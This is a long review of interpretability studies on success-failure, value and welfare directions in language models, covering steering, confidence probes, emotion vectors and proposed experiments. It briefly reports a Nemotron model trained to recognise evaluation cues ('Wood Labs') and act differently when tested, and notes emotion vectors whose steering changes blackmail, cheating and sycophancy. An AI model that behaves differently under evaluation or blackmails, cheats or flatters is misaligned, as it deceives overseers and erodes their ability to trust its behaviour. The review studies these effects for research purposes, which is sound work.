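Jiang and colleagues next had Qwen solve 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and asked it "Do you think your answer is correct?" The reading on the value axis was higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. They also sampled 100 replies per problem and counted Qwen as confident if more than half were "yes". The average reading over the last ten tokens before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75.

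This test measures the model's statements about its answer, which may not reflect whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026) report in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the confidence models state is largely unrelated to their accuracy.

Readings on the axis also correlated with backtracking. Of 4,550 AIME solutions, the 1,584 that contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck" had lower average readings than the others, and the reading dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The researchers compared solutions within the same 500-token stretch, so position in the text can't explain the difference.

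For code, the researchers gave Qwen correct and corrupted solutions to 225 programming problems, presented as its own work. They measured the gap between the average readings for correct and corrupted solutions in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Shuffling the lines gave an effect size of 1.05, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77 if both sets of readings are bell-shaped. Replacing variable names with single letters gave 0.69, and subtle bugs and syntax errors gave smaller effects. The researchers suggest that bugs and syntax errors are harder to detect because they leave the code looking much the same.

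However, a direction that tracked success should respond more to a missing colon, which stops a program from running, than to single-letter names, which normally don't stop it from working. So on code, the axis seems to respond at least partly to how orderly or familiar the text looks.

### Steering towards high and low value

Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to predict that a partial solution would turn out right, and less likely to backtrack. It also made Qwen's code shorter, with fewer comments and type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a function takes). Steering towards low value caused more backtracking and longer code with rambling comments.

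High-value steering made the model say "yes" less often when asked the inverted question, whether its answer was incorrect. This control shows that steering didn't just make the word "yes" more likely. The backtracking result has no such control. Jiang and colleagues counted phrases like "Wait" and "Hmm", so steering may have suppressed those words without changing how often the model switched approach.

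The pushes were also large: in a comparison across layers, they were 25% and 50% of the residual stream's usual length, whereas 5% was enough for emotion vectors to change Claude's behaviour. The researchers excluded any strength at which more than half of the output was degenerate. Pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects, which is evidence against general damage to the model, but the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

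The steering results also don't show whether a more confident Qwen is less accurate, because the paper reports how much the model explains its code but not how often the code works. In one of the paper's examples, a program must decide whether one string can become another by sorting parts of it. The low-value version has a long explanation, the unsteered version has only type hints, and the high-value version has neither. All three are wrong because they reject turning "ba" into "ab", which takes a single sort.

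### Training a preference for one word

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training can change what the axis responds to. They used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They then put each word on a list into the model's reply in turn and checked which had the highest reading on the axis. Training raised the share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest reading from 21%, which is about chance, to 36.2%. The models went from choosing their preferred word 27% of the time to 88%, so the axis reflects only part of what they had learned.

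The change carried over to other contexts. In ordinary sentences, the reading rose about 25 times as much on the preferred word as on control words. When the researchers asked the models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote code with fewer lines, comments and type hints. Control words did not have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. Preference training on a trivial choice can therefore affect how much a model explains in an unrelated task.

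It might also affect how careful the model is. In one published pair of solutions, the program must find when the last ant walks off a plank. The version named after the preferred word, "vase", mixes up the left-moving and right-moving ants and gives wrong answers. The one named after the control word, "candle", gets the directions right but crashes if all the ants walk the same way. A single pair can't establish an effect, but it is a reason to check accuracy as well as length.

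The effect depended on whose text contained the word. Training hardly changed how often the preferred word ranked highest in the user's message (19.3% before and 20.2% after, in ten of the models), and steering on the word there didn't make the model choose it more often. A second direction from the same conversations, the "boundary axis", contrasts the whole paragraph after the first +1 with the one before it. Steering along this axis at the preferred option in the user's message made the model choose that option more often (44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in its own work. The results also depend heavily on the choice of contrast, since two reasonable ones gave directions with different effects.

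### Political questions, benchmarks and evaluations

Jiang and colleagues then measured the model's position on the value axis just before it replied to each of 57,432 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The lowest-scoring prompts included "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?", along with open-ended requests such as one for a paragraph about living in Austria. The highest-scoring prompts were mostly requests to extract facts from a passage in a fixed format. Such requests made up 33% of the top quarter of prompts and none of the bottom quarter.

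The highest-scoring examples contain whole passages and the lowest-scoring are only a few words long, so prompt length might explain the pattern. The base model showed almost no pattern on the same prompts, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain it and that post-training made the chat model less confident about political questions. But the researchers used the chat model's axis for both models, and it may not work well in the base model.

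Fine-tuning on a benchmark raised the readings on correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not on answers from a different one. The researchers interpret this as greater confidence in the trained subject. The increase could also come from the model adapting to the style of the answers.

The last case is a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to treat mentions of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign that it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for the original Nemotron, with an AUROC near 0.8 on new rules. Before the special training, readings on this axis were about the same for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs as for those that described ordinary deployment. After it, readings were higher for the Wood Labs prompts, with an effect size of about 0.7. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or success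 may be more clearly defined for it during evaluations, because it had been trained to write type hints in them.

### Position and task completion as rival explanations

The Nemotron result shows that the method works in a second model, but nearly all the other evidence comes from Qwen3-8B. The axis comes from Qwen's activations as it reads text that Claude wrote to imitate Qwen. Those activations may differ when Qwen has to discover a rule itself. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may contain features specific to this game.

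Position in the text is the most obvious of these, but it can't explain the results on yes-or-no replies or on backtracking, because those compare similar positions. Task completion is harder to rule out. If the axis represented "the requirement has been met", steering along it should make a model state that its answer is right, stop rechecking it and explain less. Qwen did all three.

The two explanations differ when a model is doing well but still has most of the work ahead of it, because value should then be high and completion low. Researchers could, for example, compare the opening words of paragraphs by players who know the rule with those by players who are still guessing. Neither group has satisfied the rule yet, but the players who know it are much more likely to.

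### Other value and reward signals

Several groups have looked for value signals by starting from actual rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have just turned out than expected:

error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

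If a system's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with no reward yet and γ = 1, the error is +0.3. Llama 3 70B played a game that had two left-or-right choices per round and gave points only after the second. One sparse autoencoder feature correlated at 0.58 with the errors a standard learning algorithm would make. Switching off that feature made the model play worse and less like the algorithm. The 8-billion-parameter Llama played at about chance.

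*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines value as the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly. Under 1% of the coordinates in a layer were enough to predict this before the model began its answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67. Question length alone gave 0.62, so these "value neurons" may mostly detect how hard a question looks. Setting them to zero in one layer cut a model's mathematics accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random coordinates had little effect. But Xu and colleagues point out that some value neurons may have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model for reasons unrelated to value.

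A probe for expected reward can also help train a model. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a linear probe on the model's own activations. Each update used the reward minus the probe's prediction. They sampled two answers per question and predicted the reward for each from the activations of the other, because a prediction based on the same answer would bias the training. The probe was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the model. This result shows that the activations contain information about expected reward, but not that the model itself uses it.

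The evidence from Qwen3-8B itself is mixed. Li and colleagues extracted a different direction from it, one that separates good from bad outcomes in a maze. The gap between the readings for good and bad outcomes widened as an announced outcome approached, as it should if distant rewards count for less. But a value function should also predict the points still to come, and adding the direction did not improve a regression that predicted them.

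Even when a value estimate is present, the model may not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read the value of each possible move as three models crossed a partly hidden grid. In 34% to 58% of positions, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In under 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Steering with a vector based on how activations change when a move becomes better or worse had more consistent effects, and one model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%. Some of that gain may have come from another part of the system, which replaced impossible moves with the move the probe rated highest.

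Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in GPT-OSS-20B, although their estimates of value were rough. The estimates predicted only 45% of the model's moves after it had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Their clearest examples, which don't depend on those estimates, are three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it.

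## How the success-failure direction compares with the other directions

The functional welfare axis and the value axis are both meant to track how well things are going relative to a model's goal. Their effects overlap with those of older directions, as the table shows.

| Direction | Contrast used to extract it | What it tracks | What steering changes | Present before post-training? | Main models tested |
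|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and valence | Positive and negative texts | How favourable a text is, in context | Tone, sentiment judgements, some choices | Yes | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 |
| Truth | True and false statements | Truth of simple statements, other kinds less reliably | "True" and "false" labels, truthfulness scores | Yes | LLaMA, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | Whether the model will refuse, often mixed with whether the request is harmful | Refusal of harmful and harmless requests | Disputed | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
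| Emotion | Stories about one emotion and stories about many | The emotion relevant to the coming text | Preferences, blackmail, cheating, sycophancy | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 2 27B |
| Functional welfare | Maze runs ending on rewarded, punished or neutral tiles | Correct answers, and maze outcomes after maze training | Self-description, confidence, backtracking, refusal | Yes | Several families, including Qwen3 |
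| Value | Words before and after a player satisfies a hidden rule | Stated confidence, backtracking, how orderly code looks | Stated confidence, backtracking, length of code | Unknown | Qwen3-8B, one Nemotron model |

To find the sentiment, truth, refusal and emotion directions, researchers chose a concept and collected texts that differ in it. The functional welfare and value axes come from events in a task, such as reaching a tile, so they are less likely to reflect emotional vocabulary. Their names depend more on what the directions turned out to do, so either axis could actually be another direction that has the same effects.

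The column on post-training doesn't narrow the candidates much, because a direction can exist in a model that hardly uses it. Berg and Kaiser extracted valence vectors from successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, from the base model to the finished one, and found cosine similarities close to 1 between them. Yet hidden valence had little effect on the base model's choices, and most of the effect appeared during preference training. They compare this to the way maze training recruits an existing direction. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether the value axis comes from pretraining or post-training.

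### Is it sentiment?

The functional welfare axis could still be a sentiment direction, even though the maze uses neutral emoji. The emoji prevent sentiment from entering the axis through the words in the maze. But Han and colleagues argue that maze training uses a direction the model already has, and a model trained on internet text already has one for sentiment.

The results on exam questions are better evidence. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is usually no gloomier than the right one, so a direction that tracked only the text's tone shouldn't separate them. However, a model could have a general good-bad direction that covers both bad films and bad answers. The sentiment and success readings would then differ only when something is good in one sense and bad in the other, such as a cheerful report of a failure.

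Existing valence vectors are not ideal for this comparison because some of the texts used to make them describe success or failure. Berg and Kaiser's positive passages include one in which "the code compiles on the first try", and one of their four negative states is frustration. Tagliabue and colleagues derived their pain direction from a dataset with five kinds of pain, one of which is sustained confusion or repeated failure. If the functional welfare axis is close to either vector, it may be because that vector partly represents success and failure.

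Tagliabue and colleagues also made a direction for "negative world states" from sentences about things going badly in general, such as decay or taxes. In conversations, it read highest when the user was suffering. A success-failure direction should respond much less to a user's suffering, such as a migraine, as long as the model is managing to help.

The closest thing to a test of this is the experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B. The functional welfare axis moved most when the user kept rejecting answers to ordinary requests, while the probe for desperation moved most when the user was in a crisis and rejected nothing. So the axis seems more closely tied to the model's own performance than to bad things in general. But the probe for frustration also moved most on the rejected requests, so the experiment can't separate failure from frustration.

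### Is it confidence?

A model's confidence can mean how assertively it writes, how certain it is of a judgement, or how likely it thinks it is to succeed. These can differ. For example, a model that has just proved its own answer wrong is certain that the answer is wrong but has a low chance of success.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single linear feature governs how much uncertainty a model expresses in words. This feature correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. The mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. Adjusting the feature while the model ran reduced confident hallucinations in short answers by about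 30% on average.

This weakens the main evidence that the functional welfare axis measures more than confidence. Han and colleagues' confidence bins hold only one measure of confidence fixed and leave the others free to vary. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a bell-shaped distribution. Among answers with the same value on the first measure, the second still has

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

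of its original variance. A direction that followed only the second measure could therefore pass the test easily. A stronger test would match answers on several measures at once, including their reading on the verbal uncertainty feature.

The comparison also depends on where in the text researchers take the reading. According to Jiang and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model stores a representation of confidence at tokens next to its answer and retrieves it later to state its confidence, instead of working it out when someone asks. A direction read at those tokens could pick up the stored confidence even if nobody has asked for it. To compare the success-failure directions with confidence, researchers would need to read all of them at the same tokens.

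Confidence is less of a competing explanation for the value axis, because Jiang and colleagues were looking for a direction that represents the model's estimated chance of success. Their interpretation would be wrong only if the axis tracked an assertive style, or certainty about any judgement, good or bad.

Certainty alone is unlikely to explain the functional welfare axis. In maze-trained models, the axis gives opposite readings for rewarded and punished tiles, although both outcomes are equally certain once the model has reached the tile. But the axis was derived from runs of this kind, so the same test is needed on a task that wasn't used to derive it.

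### Is it correctness?

Models also represent whether they will get an answer right. Jiang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this. Afzal and colleagues found that a model's activations encode whether its written reasoning will lead to the correct answer, even before the reasoning is complete. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models' activations encode whether the upcoming answer is correct.

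Jiang and colleagues suggest that such representations could be one component of a more general value direction. The published results also fit a less interesting explanation, that the "general" direction mostly detects correct answers, because succeeding on mathematics and exam questions means answering correctly.

The best evidence against this account of the value axis comes from the models trained to prefer one word, such as "accordion". Their value-axis readings rose on that word, although it was no more correct than the others on the list. This evidence is inconclusive because the trained models may treat their preferred word as the right answer to the question.

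For the functional welfare axis, the rejected requests don't clearly separate failure from factual error. Many ordinary requests have no single right answer, but the user replied "Still wrong. Think harder", which tells the model that it has made an error. A better test would be a user rejecting a poem because they disliked its mood.

Researchers could also test the directions on false statements that have nothing to do with the model's task. If a user mentions in passing that Paris is in Japan, a truth direction should respond, but a success-failure direction should hardly respond, because the mistake doesn't affect whether the model succeeds.

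### Is it emotion?

The vector for punished moves aligns with negative emotion concepts, according to the conference abstract of the maze study, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. The interpretation depends on which emotions align most. Even "proud" and "embarrassed" would be weak evidence for a success-failure direction. People are usually proud of doing well and embarrassed by doing badly, but pride is also pleasant and embarrassment unpleasant, so a plain valence direction would put them at opposite ends too. Stories about proud people also tend to describe successes, so the emotion vector may contain a representation of success.

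Comparing emotions that are about equally pleasant but differ in how much they involve achievement would be more informative. "Loving" is as pleasant as "proud" but doesn't imply success. Grief is at least as unpleasant as embarrassment but often involves no failure. A valence direction should place the emotions in each pair close together, while a success-failure direction should place "proud" above "loving" and grief above "embarrassed". Researchers could ask people to rate each of the 171 emotions for pleasantness and for how strongly it implies success, then test which rating better predicts the projection of its vector onto the axis.

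The other way to separate emotion from failure is to hold the failure constant and change the emotional reaction. Jhaveri and colleagues object that Han and colleagues' definition of functional welfare does little to predict what a failing model will do next, since the model might cheat, give up or become apprehensive. This range of reactions is useful for testing what the axis measures, because an axis for failure should give the same reading for a calm model and a frustrated one that have failed equally badly.

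Jhaveri and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave the original Gemma and five fine-tuned versions the same conversations, each with seven rejections. Every fine-tuned version had lower frustration and desperation readings than the original, by 0.31 to 1.07 standard deviations for frustration and 0.15 to 0.43 for desperation. The published comparison doesn't include the functional welfare axis. If the reading on that axis stayed the same, it would favour the failure interpretation, whereas a fall along with frustration would favour the emotion interpretation. However, some of the fine-tuned models also got worse at noticing errors, so they might have represented the failures less accurately. The models trained on their own solutions with error-fixing examples would therefore be the best ones to test.

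### Why similar steering effects aren't enough

Steering a model towards failure on the functional welfare axis makes it doubt itself and backtrack, and so does steering it towards low value on the value axis. These similar effects don't establish that the two axes are the same direction.

Suppose that a third direction, u, represents doubt and causes the backtracking, and that each axis has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with u at its negative end. Steering five units along either axis then pushes the activations two units towards doubt, and the model backtracks equally often in both cases. This puts almost no limit on how the two axes relate to each other. Their cosine similarity could be anywhere in the range

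0.4 × 0.4 ± (1 − 0.4²) = 0.16 ± 0.84

which runs from −0.68 to 1. If they had nothing in common except doubt, it would be 0.16.

Different directions can have similar effects on a model's output. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to 25 models that were completing neutral sentences, the models commonly called themselves worthless or a failure. A researcher who had seen only this output could have named the pain direction a failure direction. Similarly, several distinct directions produce refusal.

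The measures are also coarse. A count of phrases like "Wait" goes up whether a model has found an error, become less confident or started writing in a more anxious style. Two directions that have different effects inside the model could easily get the same score.

### Why published cosines are hard to compare

Cosine similarity between the two axes would be more direct evidence, but only if both axes came from the same model and layer and from comparable contrasts.

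The choice of contrast can greatly change how similar two directions appear. Tagliabue and colleagues first measured pain against a set of controls that included fear and negative emotion, and measured fear against neutral sentences. The pain direction then had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When they measured everything against the same neutral sentences, the figures were 0.58 and 0.77. Neither pair of figures is the "true" similarity. A neutral baseline leaves the unpleasantness that pain and fear share in both directions, while a baseline full of unpleasant sentences removes much of it from the pain direction.

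As with the refusal directions, a shared baseline can make unrelated concepts look similar. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) contrasted six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements in OLMo-2 1B. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, twice the 0.26 for six moral concepts. A different method of building the directions had given the non-moral concepts similarities near zero. So a moderate cosine similarity between a success direction and an emotion direction would be weak evidence that the two are related if both came from comparisons with the same neutral text.

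Comparing directions from different layers is another problem. In Qwen3-8B, the value axes from layers before layer 13 are nearly orthogonal to those from layers after it, even though Jiang and colleagues computed them all from the same conversations with the same formula. A low cosine between a value axis from layer 21 and a welfare axis from another layer might therefore be due entirely to the difference in layers.

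The calculation usually makes no sense between different models. An activation has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, so the dot product is undefined. Even when two models have the same width, training could have arranged their concepts in unrelated directions. Versions of one model from the same training run are an exception because they start from the same weights. This is why Berg and Kaiser could compare their valence vectors across versions of OLMo.

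Researchers can compare directions across two models by running the same few thousand texts through both, projecting each model's activations onto its direction, and correlating the two lists of projections. The correlation shows whether the directions respond to the texts in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they are the same direction.

### Which comparisons exist

Han and colleagues compared the functional welfare axis with emotion vectors and controlled for one measure of confidence. Jhaveri and colleagues read the axis alongside probes for frustration and desperation, but reported no cosine similarities between them and did not ablate one while steering another. Jiang and colleagues compared the value axis with their own boundary axis.

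Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the functional welfare axis with the value axis, or any comparison of either axis with a truth direction, a refusal direction or the verbal uncertainty feature. Jiang and colleagues describe the functional welfare and value axes as related and note that their steering effects agree, but don't compare the vectors.

The missing comparison of the two success-failure directions would take fairly little work. Researchers could train a copy of Qwen3-8B in the maze, extract the functional welfare axis from the copy at layer 21, and use it in the original model, where Jiang and colleagues found the value axis. Vectors from maze-trained models do work in the versions without maze training. Researchers could then calculate the cosine similarity between the two axes and correlate their readings on the same mathematics solutions. As a baseline, they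 would need the same figures for other directions from that layer, such as sentiment and verbal uncertainty.

### Behavioural measures of wellbeing

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measure "functional wellbeing" through behaviour rather than the model's internals. They look at what models say about their state, which experiences they choose and whether they end a conversation when they can. These measures agree more closely in larger models. Ren and colleagues also estimate a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Positive personal reflection scores +2.30, creative or intellectual work +1.32, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and jailbreak attempts −1.63.

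Ren and colleagues also optimised texts and images so that a model would choose them over the alternatives. These "euphorics" raised self-reported wellbeing and made replies more positive, which they take as evidence that the measures reflect a common property. Ren told Fortune (2026) that an image optimised this way also makes a model less likely to stop a conversation. The agreement is evidence that the measures are connected, but a stimulus that only made the model's language more cheerful could change several of them at once.

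These scores agree with internal readings for some directions but not others, and they match valence best. *The Poison Is the Medicine*, a post about experiments on home equipment, extracted a valence direction from pleasant and unpleasant prompts in eight open models. The direction's average readings for Ren and colleagues' categories had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the behavioural scores. Both rankings could partly reflect how pleasant the topics are, since a direction that only measured the tone of the prompts would also rank gratitude above threats.

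The match with pain is only partial. Tagliabue and colleagues chose their examples of harm to the model from the situations that Ren and colleagues found most aversive, and the pain direction gave high readings for many of them. But conversations with a user in crisis also have a low behavioural score, at −1.34, nearly as low as jailbreak attempts. For suffering users, the pain direction's average reading was lower than for neutral conversations, while the fear and negative emotion directions gave higher readings.

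The value axis seems to rank requests differently from the behavioural scores. Its readings were highest for requests to extract facts in a fixed format, and open-ended requests made up 72% of the lowest quarter of prompts compared with 54% of the highest. Ren and colleagues' ranking puts creative work (+1.32) well above formatting data (+0.50). The studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the difference makes sense if the value axis measures expected success, because a model can be more confident of filling in a form correctly than of writing a good story and still choose the story.

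Other results also suggest that the behavioural measures have more to do with pleasantness than with success. Within a family of models, the larger ones have a larger share of negative experiences. Larger models generally succeed at more tasks, so if the measure tracked success, that share should fall with size, unless larger models are also better at recognising that a situation is bad. The published euphoric text for Qwen 2.5 72B describes sunlight, fresh bread and being loved, but no achievements. The negative counterpart for Llama 3.3 70B mentions failure, as prompts that are impossible to satisfy, but also loneliness and being forced to do harm.

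No published study seems to have measured the functional welfare axis on Ren and colleagues' categories. Doing so would provide little evidence about success, because the categories differ in activity rather than outcome. A more useful test would split one category, such as debugging, into sessions that ended with working code and sessions that didn't, then check whether both the position on the axis and the behavioural measures differ between the two groups.

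### An experiment that would separate the readings

A decisive experiment would extract all the directions from one model, at the same layer and tokens. The directions would include sentiment, truth, refusal, verbal uncertainty, at least one emotion such as desperation, the functional welfare axis and the value axis. Qwen3-8B is a reasonable choice because researchers have already found the value axis in it.

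The model would then work on short tasks that vary four things independently: whether it has achieved its goal, whether its answer is correct, whether the text is cheerful or gloomy, and whether the evidence about the outcome is strong or weak. To separate success from correctness, half of the tasks would ask for a wrong answer, such as a plausible mistake for a quiz. Three of the sixteen combinations show how the readings differ.

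| Situation | Success | Sentiment | Certainty | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is a right answer. A cheerful message proves that the answer is wrong. | Low | High | High | Low |
| The goal is a right answer. A gloomy message says that one unreliable check suggests it is right. | Fairly high | Low | Low | High |
| The goal is a wrong answer. A gloomy message proves that the answer is wrong. | High | Low | High | Low |

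With each factor coded as +1 or −1 and every combination equally common, a regression can estimate what each direction follows:

reading = β₀ + β₁ × success + β₂ × mood + β₃ × certainty + β₄ × correctness + β₅ × (success × certainty)

A sentiment direction should have a large β₂, and a truth direction should have a large β₄. The last term helps identify a direction that follows the estimated chance of success. Such a direction should have a positive β₅ as well as a positive β₁, because the estimate differs more between successes and failures when the evidence is strong. For example, strong evidence might put the chance at 95% after a success and 5% after a failure, a gap of 90 points, while weak evidence might put it at 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points. A direction for certainty itself should have a large β₃, because it should be high for proven failures as well as proven successes.

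These readings show only what each direction tracks. To find out how the directions affect behaviour, researchers would steer along one while ablating another, and calculate

retained effect = (effect of steering along A while B is ablated) / (effect of steering along A alone)

where both effects are changes from the unsteered model, with B ablated in the first case and intact in the second. The ablation has to continue through all the later layers. Removing B only where A is added would just take away the part of A that overlaps with B, and later layers could still turn the rest of A into B. With seven directions there are 42 ordered pairs to test.

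Suppose steering towards failure on the functional welfare axis stops causing backtracking when the verbal uncertainty feature is ablated, but steering along the uncertainty feature still causes it when the welfare axis is ablated. Then the welfare axis probably causes backtracking through expressed uncertainty. If each effect survives ablation of the other direction, the two directions probably cause backtracking by separate routes. However, an effect that survives almost fully (a retained effect near 1) is weaker evidence than one that nearly disappears (near 0), because the model may also hold the ablated information in other directions.

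Ablation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept, so the experiment needs control directions that the model could plausibly use. Random directions are a rather weak control. Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor and outdoor places, large and small things, and fast and slow ones, all nearly orthogonal to valence, and injected them at the same size as their valence vector. Ablating directions like these would show whether removing any meaningful concept has the same effect.

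Researchers should measure a behaviour, such as whether the model hands in its answer or checks it again, rather than count typical phrases. The two options could be labelled with randomly assigned letters. Researchers could also use Berg and Kaiser's hidden steering method, which leaves the visible text unchanged. They would steer along the functional welfare axis while the model reads about one of two equally successful approaches, turn the steering off, and ask the model which approach to continue with.
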